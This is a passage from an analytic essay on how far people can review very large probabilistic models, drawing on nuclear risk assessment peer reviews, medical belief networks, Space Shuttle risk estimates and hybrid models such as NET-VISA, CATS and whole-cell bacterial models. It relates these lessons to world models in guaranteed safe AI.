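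A technical standard from the engineering societies ASME and ANS now sets the criteria. NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), usually called Regulatory Guide 1.200, endorses the 2009 edition of the standard with some exceptions. ASME (2024) has since published a newer one. The NRC also endorses the industry's instructions for peer reviews. If a utility follows the guide, NRC staff normally don't have to review the basic model in depth and can concentrate on its key assumptions and on relevant problems that the peer reviewers found.

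The regulator thus relies on an audit that the industry organises. Anderson (2018) of the Nuclear Energy Institute sent the NRC a 2018 draft of the current instructions with the staff's comments still in the margins. The document contains unusually frank remarks about how well this arrangement works. Under the draft, the team leader needs at least ten years of experience with nuclear PRAs, and other members normally need to have helped build or manage a PRA of the same type. The utility approves every reviewer, and some may come from the same company's other plants. Only people who worked on the model are automatically excluded.

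The draft's explanation is that it is hard to find reviewers who are both completely independent and expert enough. Lewis and colleagues faced the same problem forty years earlier, when a large share of the Americans who could review the *Reactor Safety Study* worked for the reactor industry. The problem might be worse for a world model written by AI, because even fewer people would understand how the builders worked.

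The utility should also prepare a self-assessment that shows where to find the evidence for each requirement. A member of the NRC staff calls this "a very nice description" but adds that the few examples so far only gave the utility's grade for itself. A commenter also writes that if greater consistency between reviews is still only a hope after almost twenty years, the industry is "perhaps doing something fundamentally wrong".

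The staff also objected to wording that seemed to let a peer review team approve a new method of analysis by itself. Within two years, the NRC had endorsed specific requirements for reviewing such methods. An NRC official told the agency's safety advisers that this was a key part of the new Regulatory Guide 1.200, because it allows utilities to adopt new methods through peer review. The draft already required reviewers of a new method to know the technical area and to have had no part in writing it, and it asked for evidence from operating experience, tests, comparisons or acceptance by other scientists. These conditions are much easier to meet for a new way of modelling pump failures than for a new kind of world model.

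### How much of a model the reviewers read

The 2006 instructions combine a "horizontal slice", which is a broad look at every area, with a "vertical slice", which follows selected examples down to the underlying models, data and documents. If reviewers notice something odd, they investigate further. The instructions acknowledge that in practice reviewers tend to react to what the utility shows them, and the checklists are meant to remind them of what might be missing.

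How complete the review must be is disputed. Anderson's draft quotes a sentence from the standard saying that a review "need not assess all aspects of the PRA against all requirements", as long as the reviewers see enough to agree on whether the methods and their use are adequate. NRC staff objected that reviewers must cover every requirement. Anderson replied that the industry couldn't edit a quotation from the standard. But the revised draft also says that in a full review the team must either review each requirement or record that it does not apply.

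Even under the stricter rule, a reviewer can cover every requirement without reading every part of the model. For example, if the builders must give a source for each failure probability, a reviewer can judge whether the model meets that requirement after looking at some of the probabilities. The draft therefore expects team leaders to know how to decide such questions on the preponderance of evidence.

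Reviewers don't have time to check every item, so they have to sample. The draft recommends five to eight reviewers for a full review, each with about a week of preparation and a week on site, which comes to 400 to 640 hours in total at 40 hours a week. At five minutes per item, the rate used in the earlier estimate for a model with 40,000 links, they could read 4,800 to 7,680 items if they did nothing else. But they also have to tour the plant, question the builders, examine test runs and agree on their conclusions.

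Reviewers choose their vertical slices by judgement rather than at random, so they can't extrapolate their findings to the rest of the model. The same limit applies to spot checks in a financial audit.

A full review normally happens only once. Later reviews cover substantial changes to the model, and the team also checks the utility's process for keeping the model consistent with the plant. By 2018 every US plant had had a peer review, though some predated the standard. The nuclear record therefore supports the claim that outsiders can review large explicit models routinely and at modest cost. It gives much less support to the "fully audited" model that Level 3 of guaranteed safe AI requires, because these reviews rely on sampling and on shared methods that engineers have developed since the 1970s.

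### Modelling a whole site

PRAs have three levels, which are unrelated to the levels of guaranteed safe AI. A Level 1 PRA estimates how often core damage occurs. Level 2 adds how much radioactive material escapes, and Level 3 adds the harm to people and land. Most routine applications need only Level 1 and a limited form of Level 2, so the standard that the NRC endorses covers only those. Reviewers less often examine full Level 2 and Level 3 analyses, which are closer to what AI safety would need from a world model.

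The NRC has been working on a much broader model, which covers the spent fuel at a site as well as the reactors. Coles, Short and colleagues (2020) describe it as a full-scope Level 3 PRA for an entire site, with a four-loop pressurised water reactor as the reference plant. The NRC's commissioners approved the project in 2011, and the first draft reports for public comment appeared 11 years later, in 2022, whereas the *Reactor Safety Study* took three years.

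Much of the difficulty comes from periods of low power and shutdown. During an outage, workers may open the reactor, lower the water level and take safety equipment out of service, so the ways an accident could happen change from one stage to the next. For example, ten operating states, five kinds of hazard and three types of outage would give 150 combinations, and many would need their own event trees. Coles and colleagues report that the project team had to decide which combinations to model first.

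Even a full-scope model of one site thus depends on decisions about what to leave out. Lewis and colleagues accepted that no set of event trees and fault trees can be mathematically complete, and asked instead for reasonable assurance that the omitted accidents contribute little to the risk. For an outage, a reviewer can look for that assurance in the maintenance schedule, the plant's drawings and the records of earlier outages.

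## Errors that a review of the parts can miss

Reviewers of a large model mostly examine its parts, such as a link, a gate or the source of a number. A model can pass such a review and still give wrong answers, because the software may combine correct parts badly or the model may leave out something important. Both problems get worse as models grow.

### The cost of an exact answer

The obvious way to calculate a diagnosis in QMR-DT is to sum over every combination of its 534 diseases. There are 2⁵³⁴ combinations, a number with 161 digits. *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases* (Heckerman, 1989) describes a much faster method called Quickscore.

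Findings that the patient doesn't have are easy to handle. Under noisy-OR, the probability that a finding is absent is a product with one factor for each disease (leaving out the leak):

P(finding absent) = Π [P(disease i absent) + P(disease i present) × (1 − qᵢ)].

A finding that is present doesn't split up this way, because any of several diseases may have caused it. Quickscore therefore works from absences. For two findings,

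P(both present) = 1 − P(first absent) − P(second absent) + P(both absent).

If the three probabilities on the right are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.75, the answer is 0.05. The number of terms doubles with each additional positive finding, from four for two findings to about a million for 20 and about a trillion for 40. On a 1989 Macintosh, Quickscore could typically handle nine positive findings in under a minute, but it finished only a quarter of 400 test cases within 15 minutes. Even a computer that processed a billion terms a second would take 18 minutes for 40 findings and about 37 years for 60.

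Rounding errors become a problem even sooner. Quickscore adds and subtracts numbers close to one to compute a result that may be tiny. Heckerman's computer carried about 19 decimal places, so the answers became unreliable when the probability of a patient's findings fell below about 10⁻¹⁹, which typically happened with more than 15 positive findings. A reviewer could have approved the formula and all 40,740 links without noticing this problem.

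Heckerman cites Gregory Cooper's proof that exact inference in belief networks is NP-hard. An algorithm that solved every such network in polynomial time would therefore give a polynomial-time solution to every problem in NP. Whether such an algorithm exists is the P versus NP question, which is still open in late 2026. Quickscore's running time doubles with each finding, but NP-hardness doesn't imply that every algorithm's must, and many individual networks are easy to solve.

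Making a model more realistic can also make it harder to solve. Quickscore computes exact probabilities, but it depends on QMR-DT's simplifications, and Heckerman saw no straightforward way to extend it to diseases that vary in severity or cause one another. If an auditor had insisted on adding the missing link between a narrowed aortic valve and heart failure, Quickscore would no longer have worked. Shwe and colleagues estimated disease probabilities by random simulation, and the team checked such estimates against Quickscore on the simple model. The neural inference machine in the 2025 Scientist AI design would need a similar check, but exact answers would be available only for small test problems.

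### Cut sets that the software discards

Programs for reactor models usually add up the frequencies of minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause an accident. Epstein and Rauzy (2005), in *Can We Trust PSA?*, explain how this can go wrong in both directions. (PSA is another name for PRA.)

Adding the probabilities of cut sets counts their overlaps more than once, which makes the total too high. Suppose a system fails if any three of its six components fail, and each component fails independently with probability 0.1. There are 20 sets of three, each with probability 0.001, so the sum is 0.020, while the exact probability is 0.01585. The error is negligible when all the probabilities are small, but it grows when some are large, as they may be for equipment failures in a strong earthquake.

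The total can also be too low, because a large model has too many cut sets to list and the software discards those below a cutoff frequency. If it keeps 1,000 cut sets with a frequency of 10⁻⁹ each, they add up to 10⁻⁶. A million discarded sets of 10⁻¹¹ each would add 10⁻⁵, so the full total would be eleven times the estimate.

Epstein and Rauzy used binary decision diagrams to measure the errors in a real model. These diagrams store yes/no logic in a form that gives exact probabilities but can take up enormous amounts of memory. They managed to solve all 181 accident sequences in a large nuclear model. They concluded that the standard method "gives wrong results in a significant proportion of cases", but warned against drawing firm conclusions from one model.

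Epstein told the NRC's safety advisers that the standard software had underestimated the frequency of 53 sequences, overestimated that of 128, and ranked them in the wrong order (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Official Transcript of Proceedings*, 2007). An adviser asked whether the largest errors affected only sequences too rare to matter, and Epstein couldn't remember. In other models he had studied, errors in individual sequences had almost cancelled out, so the total frequency of core damage was nearly right. He called this fortuitous. But for a cooling-water system at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, the standard estimate was too low by a factor of ten.

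Another of his examples is the largest core-damage sequence in one American model. The cut sets that the software kept for that sequence came from only the top four of the fault tree's 133 levels and used about 5% of the gates. Reviewers could have spent most of their time on logic that did not affect the result for that sequence.

Discarding cut sets can also mislead reviewers about what to check. Suppose a valve fails with probability 10⁻⁶ and causes an accident only together with a second failure of probability 10⁻⁸. Their cut set has a probability of 10⁻¹⁴, so software with a cutoff of 10⁻¹³ discards it and leaves the valve off its list of important components. But if the valve were certain to fail, the probability of this accident would be 10⁻⁸, a million times higher. A reviewer who relied on the list would not check the valve's failure probability, even if it were badly wrong.

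Ken Canavan of EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, replied at the same meeting that the standard approximations work well if modellers follow the rules. His team had tested models of four US plants from four utilities. As the team lowered the cutoff, the total settled at a value slightly too high, which is the safe direction for an error. Large errors came from misuse, such as entering 365, the number of days in a year, where the method needs a small probability. Canavan also said that nobody would review the discarded cut sets anyway, giving number 2,751,000 as an example.

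Canavan's evidence is fairly reassuring about the total, although he admitted to showing the best of the four graphs. It is weaker on the ranking of components, which his team had only begun to test. Epstein cited work on a French model in which the ranking kept changing with the cutoff, even when the total might be good enough. After the Lewis review, the NRC advised trusting comparisons more than totals, but discarding cut sets can make comparisons less reliable than the total.

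A plant's peer review may not catch such errors, because many plants share the same software. Epstein said that nobody had ever peer-reviewed RISKMAN, a program he sold.

Better algorithms can remove some of these errors. Epstein reported that Olivier Nusbaumer had solved a very large fault-tree model of Switzerland's Leibstadt plant exactly, without discarding anything. But even an exact solution can't include an event that nobody put in the model. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) report in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* that the plant's risk model now has 21,730 basic events, 4,260 fault trees and more than 10,000 pages of documentation. They write that only highly specialised experts can even attempt to understand such models fully.

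### What plant models left out

The Leibstadt model starts from more than 200 initiating events, including 66 internal fires, 26 earthquakes, three aircraft crashes and a solar storm. Even lists this long have gaps. Wheatley and colleagues cite NRC figures showing that the agency's models failed to capture 30% of the significant precursors at US plants between 2000 and 2010. Precursors are events that would have damaged a reactor core if more had gone wrong.

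The first two major accidents also had causes that the models of the time did not include. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) attributes the 1979 core melt at Three Mile Island mainly to inadequate diagnostic equipment in the control room. The *Reactor Safety Study* had left this factor out of its estimate of how often emergency cooling would fail. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses did not yet cover.

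The Fukushima plant had 13 backup diesel generators, and the tsunami of March 2011 disabled all but one of them. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, uses this example to show how badly an assumption of independence can fail. If each generator has a 10% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent, the chance that exactly 12 fail is 13 × 10⁻¹² × 0.9, or about 10⁻¹¹. This calculation is deliberately naive and is not the plant's own estimate. But if a wave that floods nearly all of the generators comes once in 1,000 years, the chance is about 10⁻³, a hundred million times higher. A reviewer could check each generator's failure rate and still miss the error, because it lies in the assumption that the failures are independent.

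Benjamin and colleagues count Fukushima as a known risk but acknowledge that others would call it underappreciated. An analyst may well include tsunamis in a model but underestimate their frequency or size. A reviewer can question an existing entry more easily than notice a missing one.

### Predicted and observed accident rates

By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years. Even the number of accidents in that time depends on what counts as an accident.

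| Count | Accidents | What it includes | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raju | 8 | Each reactor with a significant melting of fuel | 1 in 1,900 |
| Wheatley and colleagues | 5 | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima | 1 in 3,000 |
| Benjamin and colleagues | 3 | The same, with Fukushima counted once | 1 in 5,000 |

Raju compares the record with manufacturers' predictions for newer designs. Areva, for example, claimed 7.08 × 10⁻⁷ core-damage accidents a year for its European Pressurised Reactor. At that rate, all the world's reactors should have had about 0.01 accidents by 2012. Raju assumes at first that all accident rates are equally likely, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate a probability of 5 × 10⁻²⁴ that the true rate is as low as Areva's figure.

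To address the objection that the accidents happened at older reactors, Raju repeats the calculation assuming that safety improves exponentially as the industry gains experience. Even with Fukushima counted as one accident, the probability is only about 10⁻¹¹.

This answer has two weaknesses. Raju allows safety to have improved by at most a factor of 50 since the early commercial reactors, while Wheatley and colleagues estimate that the core-damage frequency of US plants fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island. Raju's method also gives all reactors running at the same time the same accident rate, so it can't represent a new design that is much safer than the older plants still running. The calculation is strong evidence that the world's reactors as a group never had a rate near 7 × 10⁻⁷, but it can't show that Areva was wrong about its own design.

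A fairer comparison uses predictions for the reactors that produced the record. The *Reactor Safety Study* predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. Benjamin and colleagues put the actual rate at about four times that, or ten times counting only the years up to Chernobyl. Wheatley and colleagues calculate that a rate of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, typical of the better estimates for existing plants, would give an 86% chance of no core melts in 15,000 reactor-years.

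Wheatley and colleagues estimate the current rate of core damage by adding up each precursor's probability of leading to core damage and dividing by the reactor-years of operation. For example, ten precursors with a 1% probability each in 1,000 reactor-years would give 0.1/1,000, or 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. For the United States, the results support present-day estimates below 10⁻⁴.

The method isn't fully independent of the models it tests, because its probabilities come from PRAs and one author works at the Leibstadt plant. It can also miss rare disasters until they happen. For Japan, South Korea and India together, the events of March 2011 contribute 12.1 × 10⁻⁴ to the estimated rate, while all other precursors contribute about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, so the same analysis a year earlier would have missed about nine-tenths of the total.

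### The Space Shuttle in hindsight

NASA had a rare chance to check how much its early risk estimates had missed. *Shuttle Risk Progression* uses the risk model from the end of the Shuttle programme, informed by 30 years of flights, to calculate the risk at earlier milestones. It estimates that the probability of losing the crew on the first flight, in 1981, was 1 in 12.

Benjamin and colleagues then removed what NASA had learned from its two fatal accidents, the loss of Challenger in 1986 and of Columbia in 2003, and the same model gave a risk of 1 in 42. A thorough analysis in 1981 might therefore have found less than a third of the risk. By Challenger's last flight, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have shown. Some actual predictions were far worse. One early analysis gave a risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, though another gave a much more realistic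 1 in 35.

In the Challenger and Columbia accidents, parts of the vehicle interacted in ways the designers had not intended. Hot gas leaking past a seal in one of Challenger's boosters struck the external fuel tank, and foam from Columbia's tank punctured a wing. Benjamin and colleagues write that tests of separate subsystems tend not to reveal such interactions. Reviews of separate parts of a model would presumably miss them for the same reason. The estimated risk also rose unexpectedly, by about 80%, when NASA followed a directive to stop using Freon in applying the foam and more debris struck the Shuttle.

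The Shuttle's 24 safe flights before the Challenger accident were little protection against overconfidence. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 12 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights would have been (11/12)²⁴, or about 12%. At 1 in 42, it would have been 56%. The safe flights therefore favoured the 1 in 42 estimate by a factor of only about 4.5.

The retrospective figures are model estimates too, and they can include only the dangers that NASA eventually discovered. But there is similar evidence from unmanned rockets, which failed often enough for analysts to count the losses directly. The Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets initially failed at about ten times the rate from known risks, and the American Atlas at about three times. Delta showed almost no gap, because its builders had started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Omissions are therefore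 less of a concern for a system that closely resembles one with a long record.

For all these launch vehicles, the total risk halved after roughly 40 flights, as engineers fixed each problem that appeared. Dalrymple and colleagues use a similar example to support quantitative safety engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. But bridge builders had many collapses to learn from, and nobody wants to improve a model of AI catastrophes by learning from repeated catastrophes.

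### The chance that the analysis itself is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a way to allow for such failures. A risk analysis gives the probability of a catastrophe if the analysis is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the analysis is sound, the overall probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose an analysis gives a risk of 10⁻⁶ but has a 10⁻³ chance of containing a serious flaw, and the risk is 10⁻² if it does. The total risk is then 10⁻⁶ × 0.999 + 10⁻² × 10⁻³, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. This is about eleven times the claimed risk, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Lowering the claimed risk to 10⁻⁹ would still leave a total of about 10⁻⁵.

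A 10⁻³ chance of a flaw may be too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In another study, about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying.

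P(X | not A), the risk if the analysis is flawed, is the hardest number to defend. If it were 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻², the possibility of a flaw would add only 10⁻⁸ to the risk, and the original claim would barely change. A flawed proof that a bridge is safe doesn't mean that the bridge will fall. Critics might also say that errors can make an estimate too high. Ord and colleagues answer that when the claimed risk is extremely small, almost any other value is higher.

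They also separate three ways for an analysis to fail: an inadequate theory, an inadequate model or a wrong calculation. Suppose the theory has a 0.999 chance of being sound, the model 0.99 and the calculation 0.999. The chance that all three are sound is then 0.988, which leaves a 1.2% chance of a flaw. With the same 10⁻² risk if the analysis is flawed, the total risk is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. A perfect proof checker would remove the calculation errors but lower the total only to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, because most of the risk comes from the model. A second argument for safety would help more, provided it didn't depend on the same model.

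### Building model error into the guarantee

Guaranteed safe AI has a reply to this, which is to include uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. Besides covering several world models at once, the guarantee can allow for errors that remain. Suppose that at each step of the AI system's operation, the world model is wrong with probability at most ε, given that it has been right so far. A guarantee proved for n steps then holds with probability at least

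(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A system that takes one step a second would reach 1,000 steps in about 17 minutes. To keep the figure at 99%, ε would have to be about 10⁻⁵ for 1,000 steps and 10⁻⁸ for a million. The figure is a lower limit, since many errors in a world model would do no harm. For example, the AI might misjudge the weather on a day when the weather doesn't matter. To claim a higher figure, a developer has to show which errors are harmless, and that requires knowledge of the world beyond the model.

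A developer could estimate ε by comparing the model's predictions with what happens. If the model made no errors on 300,000 steps representative of those the system will face in use, the developer could be about 95% confident that ε was below 10⁻⁵. But rare events may not appear in the sample at all. Years of ordinary operation at Fukushima, for example, would have provided millions of correct predictions but no test of how the model handled a tsunami.

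Dalrymple and colleagues make much the same point in arguing that testing alone can't guarantee the safety of advanced AI. They expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, and say that people should assume conditions will change after the tests. The same objection applies to an ε measured by testing. Experts could estimate ε by judgement instead, but the guarantee would be only as reliable as their sense of what the model leaves out. Past projects could provide a rough correction, such as the factor of five for the Shuttle before Challenger, but that factor comes from a single type of vehicle, and engineers could calculate it only after both accidents.

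## Hybrid models and very large knowledge bases

Hand-built models grow only as fast as people can supply their numbers. In a hybrid model, people write the structure, and data or simulation supplies most of the rest. Reviewers have less to read, but they also have less to compare the fitted numbers with, because these come from a dataset and a method rather than an expert or a textbook. The table lists four hybrid models, followed by two much larger stores of facts.

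| Model or store | Subject | What people can read | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| NET-VISA | Earthquakes and explosions | Four components with short formulas | Analysts' lists of events |
| CATS | Airline accidents | About 1,400 variables and 5,000 arrows | Accident history, which the builders had also used as input |
| *M. genitalium* model | A very simple bacterium | 28 submodels in nearly 3,000 pages of code | Laboratory measurements |
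| *E. coli* model | A common gut bacterium | Over 10,000 equations | Laboratory measurements, some of them withheld from the builders' fitting |
| Cyc | Common sense | Tens of millions of logical statements | Samples of its answers |
| Knowledge Vault | Facts from the web | 1.6 billion possible facts | A sample compared with another collection of facts |

### NET-VISA

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. To monitor it, the treaty organisation runs sensors around the world and a data centre in Vienna, where software works out when and where seismic events occurred. *NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013) describes a probabilistic model for this task. Its input is a list of arrivals, the times when software at one of about 120 seismic stations detects a possible wave. Up to 90% of these detections are false. The centre's older system missed nearly a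 third of the events in the relevant range of magnitudes, and about half of the events it reported were spurious, so a large team of analysts had to correct its output.

NET-VISA is a generative model, meaning that it describes step by step how the arrivals come about:

1. **Events.** Earthquakes and explosions happen at random, 4.6 times an hour on average. With each whole step up in magnitude, events become ten times rarer. Their locations follow the historical record with a weight of 99.9%. The remaining 0.1% is spread evenly over the Earth to allow for explosions and new seismic activity.
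2. **True arrivals.** Each event sends out 14 types of wave. For each type and station, a formula gives the probability of detection from the event's magnitude, depth and distance. If the station detects the wave, the arrival time is the time of the event, plus a travel time from standard tables, plus a random error. Similar rules cover the wave's direction and strength.
3. **False arrivals.** Noise produces arrivals at a different rate at each station.
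4. **Coda arrivals.** The tail of a wave can trigger the detector again. Up to half of all arrivals are of this kind, and without this component the software would invent events to explain them.

An inference algorithm then finds the events that best explain the arrivals. It first treats every arrival as false, then proposes events, reassigns arrivals to them, and deletes any event that makes the explanation less probable. It also uses the silence of stations that detected nothing as evidence, which older methods typically ignore. If two stations each had an 80% chance of detecting a proposed event but reported nothing, each silence multiplies the event's score by 0.2, so together they cut it to 4% of what it would otherwise be.

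A seismologist could probably read the four components in a day, but the fitted part is much larger. The detection formula alone has 15 weights for each of 14 wave types at each of 120 stations, or about 25,000 in total. For stations with little data, the weights are estimated partly from the average over all stations.

The short readable part contains some important choices. One is the 0.1% weight, which at 4.6 events an hour amounts to about 40 events a year spread evenly over the whole Earth. The prior probability of a secret test in a region without earthquakes would come almost entirely from this weight, so a reviewer has good reason to question it. The builders also point out some doubtful assumptions, such as treating events as independent even though earthquakes cause aftershocks.

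Arora and colleagues tested NET-VISA on seven days of data that they hadn't used for training. Judged against the analysts' final bulletin, NET-VISA missed about 60% fewer events than the older system without reporting more false ones. If the older system misses a third of events, NET-VISA would miss about 13%. The data centre's evaluation broadly confirmed the result. The comparison may understate the gain, because the analysts had started from the older system's output. For the continental United States, a more comprehensive catalogue confirmed some events that NET-VISA had found and the analysts had missed.

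The data centre has since deployed the model, according to Arora, Arora and colleagues (2021). In a conference presentation, Arora reports that NET-VISA added about 10% more events to the centre's reviewed bulletin. Its developers keep retraining it on historical data, so an audit of its weights would soon be out of date. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (Russell, 2017) describes a follow-on system, SIGVISA, which starts from the raw waveforms instead of a list of arrivals. It still has variables that people can interpret, such as the time and amplitude of each wave.

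These results are strong evidence that a hybrid model can beat a well-tuned conventional system at a difficult practical task. They are much weaker evidence about the model's performance on nuclear tests, because man-made events are so rare that they hardly affect an average over all events.

### The Dutch model of airline accidents

In October 1992 a Boeing 747 freighter crashed into an apartment complex in Amsterdam. During the later debate about expanding Schiphol airport, the Dutch parliament required the government to develop a causal model of aviation safety. A group of universities, institutes and consultancies built the model, known as CATS, between 2005 and 2008, and the Dutch Ministry of Transport's *Causal Model for Air Transport Safety* (2009) describes it.

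The builders started with 33 accident scenarios and modeled each one with event sequences and fault trees, much like those in a reactor model. They then merged these into a single Bayesian network. In over 100 places in the network, the outcome depends on whether somebody makes a mistake. Three smaller models, for pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance technicians, estimate the probability of a mistake from factors such as fatigue and experience.

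In one scenario, a pilot becomes spatially disoriented on 8.36 × 10⁻⁸ of flights. The crew then fails to keep control in 38.3% of these cases, so the model gives 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ collisions with the ground per flight.

CATS has a few thousand such numbers, and readers can trace them through a separate database that records the source and quality of each. In the diagrams, green marks numbers taken directly from event data, blue marks those based on the distribution of causes in past events, white marks those deduced from other numbers, and yellow marks expert judgement. Many published medical networks lack this documentation.

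The builders checked their calculations by working through each fault tree from the top down and again from the bottom up, and by comparing the results with those of a separate version written as a Bayesian network. But they had used all the available data to build and calibrate the model, so they had none left for an independent test. They postponed case studies and comparisons with other models to a later project.

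After adding dependencies between accidents, the builders calibrated the model so that total accident frequencies still matched history. They tried to confine any large percentage errors to the accident types that contributed least to the total, so the total could be right while the estimate for a rare type of accident was badly wrong.

The modelled influence of safety management on human performance rested entirely on expert judgement. The ministry's report warns that differences of a factor of 1.5 build up quickly over several layers of a model. Over six layers they could reach a factor of 11 (1.5⁶). Even so, a member of the project's expert committee described CATS as "the second best representation of the reality", after reality itself.

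The model received at least two outside reviews in October 2008. DEGAS, a committee that advised the minister, called it state of the art in *Advies betreffende het Causale Model van Luchtvaartveiligheid* (2008) and recommended using it first for strategic questions. Mosleh, Groth and colleagues reviewed it for the Dutch aviation directorate in *Peer Review of Causal Model of Air Transport System (CATS)* (2008). Mosleh also belonged to the project's own expert group, so this review was less independent than it may sound, as are many peer reviews of reactor models.

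The ministry planned to use CATS to support risk-based safety oversight, and the minister presented it to parliament in January 2010 (Dutch Ministry of Transport, *Veiligheidsbeleid Burgerluchtvaart*, 2010). Its clearest later use was as source material for other models. In 2013 an American working group built a US risk model starting from the CATS diagrams and a similar European model. The European work was based on accidents that had happened, so the group added possible accidents that hadn't yet happened. Another European project extended the CATS scenarios to cover emerging risks. Engineers evidently found the diagrams useful, but they could reuse them without trusting the full network's probabilities.

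### Whole-cell models

Biologists can test a model far more often than accident analysts can, because they can grow more bacteria. In 2012 Karr and colleagues published the first model to cover nearly all the molecular activity in a cell, that of the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium*, which has only 525 genes. According to the review *Multi-scale models of whole cells* (2023), the model has 1,900 parameters from over 900 publications. Its 28 submodels each simulate one process, such as metabolism or the copying of DNA, using whatever mathematics suits that process.

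The submodels run separately for one simulated second at a time. *Summary of the DREAM8 Parameter Estimation Challenge* reports that they are linked through 16 shared state variables. This makes the model easier to review, because a specialist in metabolism can read one submodel without mastering the other 27. But the reviewer may also have to read the code, because the published paper doesn't fully specify some of the equations, as *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* points out.

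Testing is slow because simulating one cell takes about a day on one processor core. Raising and lowering each of the 1,900 parameters once would take 3,800 core-days, or about a month on 128 cores. Reviewers would also need to repeat each test several times, since chance events make every simulated cell different.

Karr and colleagues simulated 128 normal cells. *Construction of Multiscale Genome-Scale Metabolic Models* reports that the results agreed with experiments on doubling time, chemical composition and gene expression. But only 27.5% of the parameter values came from measurements of *M. genitalium* itself, according to *Simultaneous cross-evaluation of heterogeneous E. coli datasets via mechanistic simulation* (Macklin, Ahn-Horst and colleagues, 2020). Macklin and colleagues then built a model of *E. coli*, a much better-studied bacterium.

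Macklin and colleagues' *E. coli* model covers 1,214 genes, or 43% of those whose function is well understood. All 19,119 parameter values came from *E. coli* data, and thousands of published studies contributed to them. An auditor who checked only the sources would probably have approved nearly all of these values. But when they ran the model, the simulated cells took 125 minutes to double, compared with 44 minutes in the laboratory.

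To find the cause, the team ran 20,000 short simulations, each with a random 10% of the parameters multiplied or divided by five. The results pointed mainly to the cell's machinery for making RNA and proteins. Increasing either RNA polymerase, which makes RNA, or ribosomes, which make proteins, wasn't enough alone, but increasing both gave the right doubling time. The new amounts also agreed with measurements the team had not used to build the model.

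That agreement is important because the team had chosen the new values to match the doubling time, so a correct doubling time no longer tested the model. The adjustment could also have hidden an error elsewhere, as the adjusted probabilities in Iliad did. A contradiction between measurements shows that something is wrong, but deciding which measurement to change takes further evidence.

Protein lifetimes provided a stronger test. For most proteins, the model used a standard rule that predicts the lifetime from the protein's first amino acid. A protein's production and loss should balance in a steadily growing cell, but for about 15% of the proteins they differed by more than a factor of ten. The team chose seven of these proteins, predicted whether each lasted longer or shorter than the rule implied, and then measured their lifetimes. All seven predictions were right. One protein, CdsA, lasted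 for hours instead of minutes, which explained why simulated cells kept running out of it.

Later models add more detail. A Stanford thesis, *A computational whole-cell model of Escherichia coli*, extends the *E. coli* model to the process that attaches amino acids to the molecules that carry them to the ribosome. In 2025 a group at the University of Illinois ran a three-dimensional simulation of the whole life cycle of a bacterium with 493 genes. The results matched measured doubling times and ribosome counts.

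A person reading the *E. coli* model would have been unlikely to notice that its cells grew too slowly, because the growth rate depends on thousands of numbers at once. Testing the model's output exposed the problem because biologists could measure how fast real bacteria grow.

### Cyc and Knowledge Vault

Some collections of explicit knowledge are far larger than any of these models. Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to give computers common sense. It grew to tens of millions of statements in a logical language, many of them written by hand. A typical statement might be that a person can't be in two places at once. Most have no probability attached. They hold by default, and a more specific statement can override them.

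Knowledge Vault, which Google researchers presented in 2014, extracted possible facts from web pages, such as where a person was born, and estimated the probability that each was true. It collected 1.6 billion possible facts, about 271 million of which had an estimated probability of at least 0.9.

Checking all 271 million facts in the store at five minutes each would take more than 11,000 person-years. But reviewers can estimate the error rate from a random sample, as with PATHFINDER's parameters, and the sample doesn't have to grow with the store. If they check 1,000 facts and find 50 wrong, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is between 3.7% and 6.4%, which means between 10 and 17 million errors in the whole store.

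The Google team tested its probabilities by comparing a sample of facts with Freebase, a public knowledge base. The team counted a fact as true if Freebase contained it, counted it as false if Freebase gave only other answers to the same question, and left it out if Freebase had no answer. This let the team test far more facts than people could check by hand. But the method could mark a correct fact as false, for example if Freebase listed only one of a person's two professions. The sample was also not fully representative, because it left out subjects on which Freebase had nothing, where a new store would be most useful.

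Cyc's owner kept most of the knowledge base private, so outsiders mainly saw samples of its answers. In a 2003 trial, for example, chemistry experts graded Cyc and two rival systems on exam questions that the builders hadn't seen. The builders had added chemistry knowledge for the trial, so the grades are weak evidence about the millions of everyday statements already in Cyc.

Even a perfectly accurate list of facts wouldn't be a world model. Suppose Knowledge Vault gave a probability of 0.98 that the statement "burnt toast can set off smoke detectors" is true. The probability that a detector sounds when somebody burns toast is a different number, 0.40 in the smoke detector network. A verifier needs the second number, along with the probabilities for other causes and a rule for combining them.

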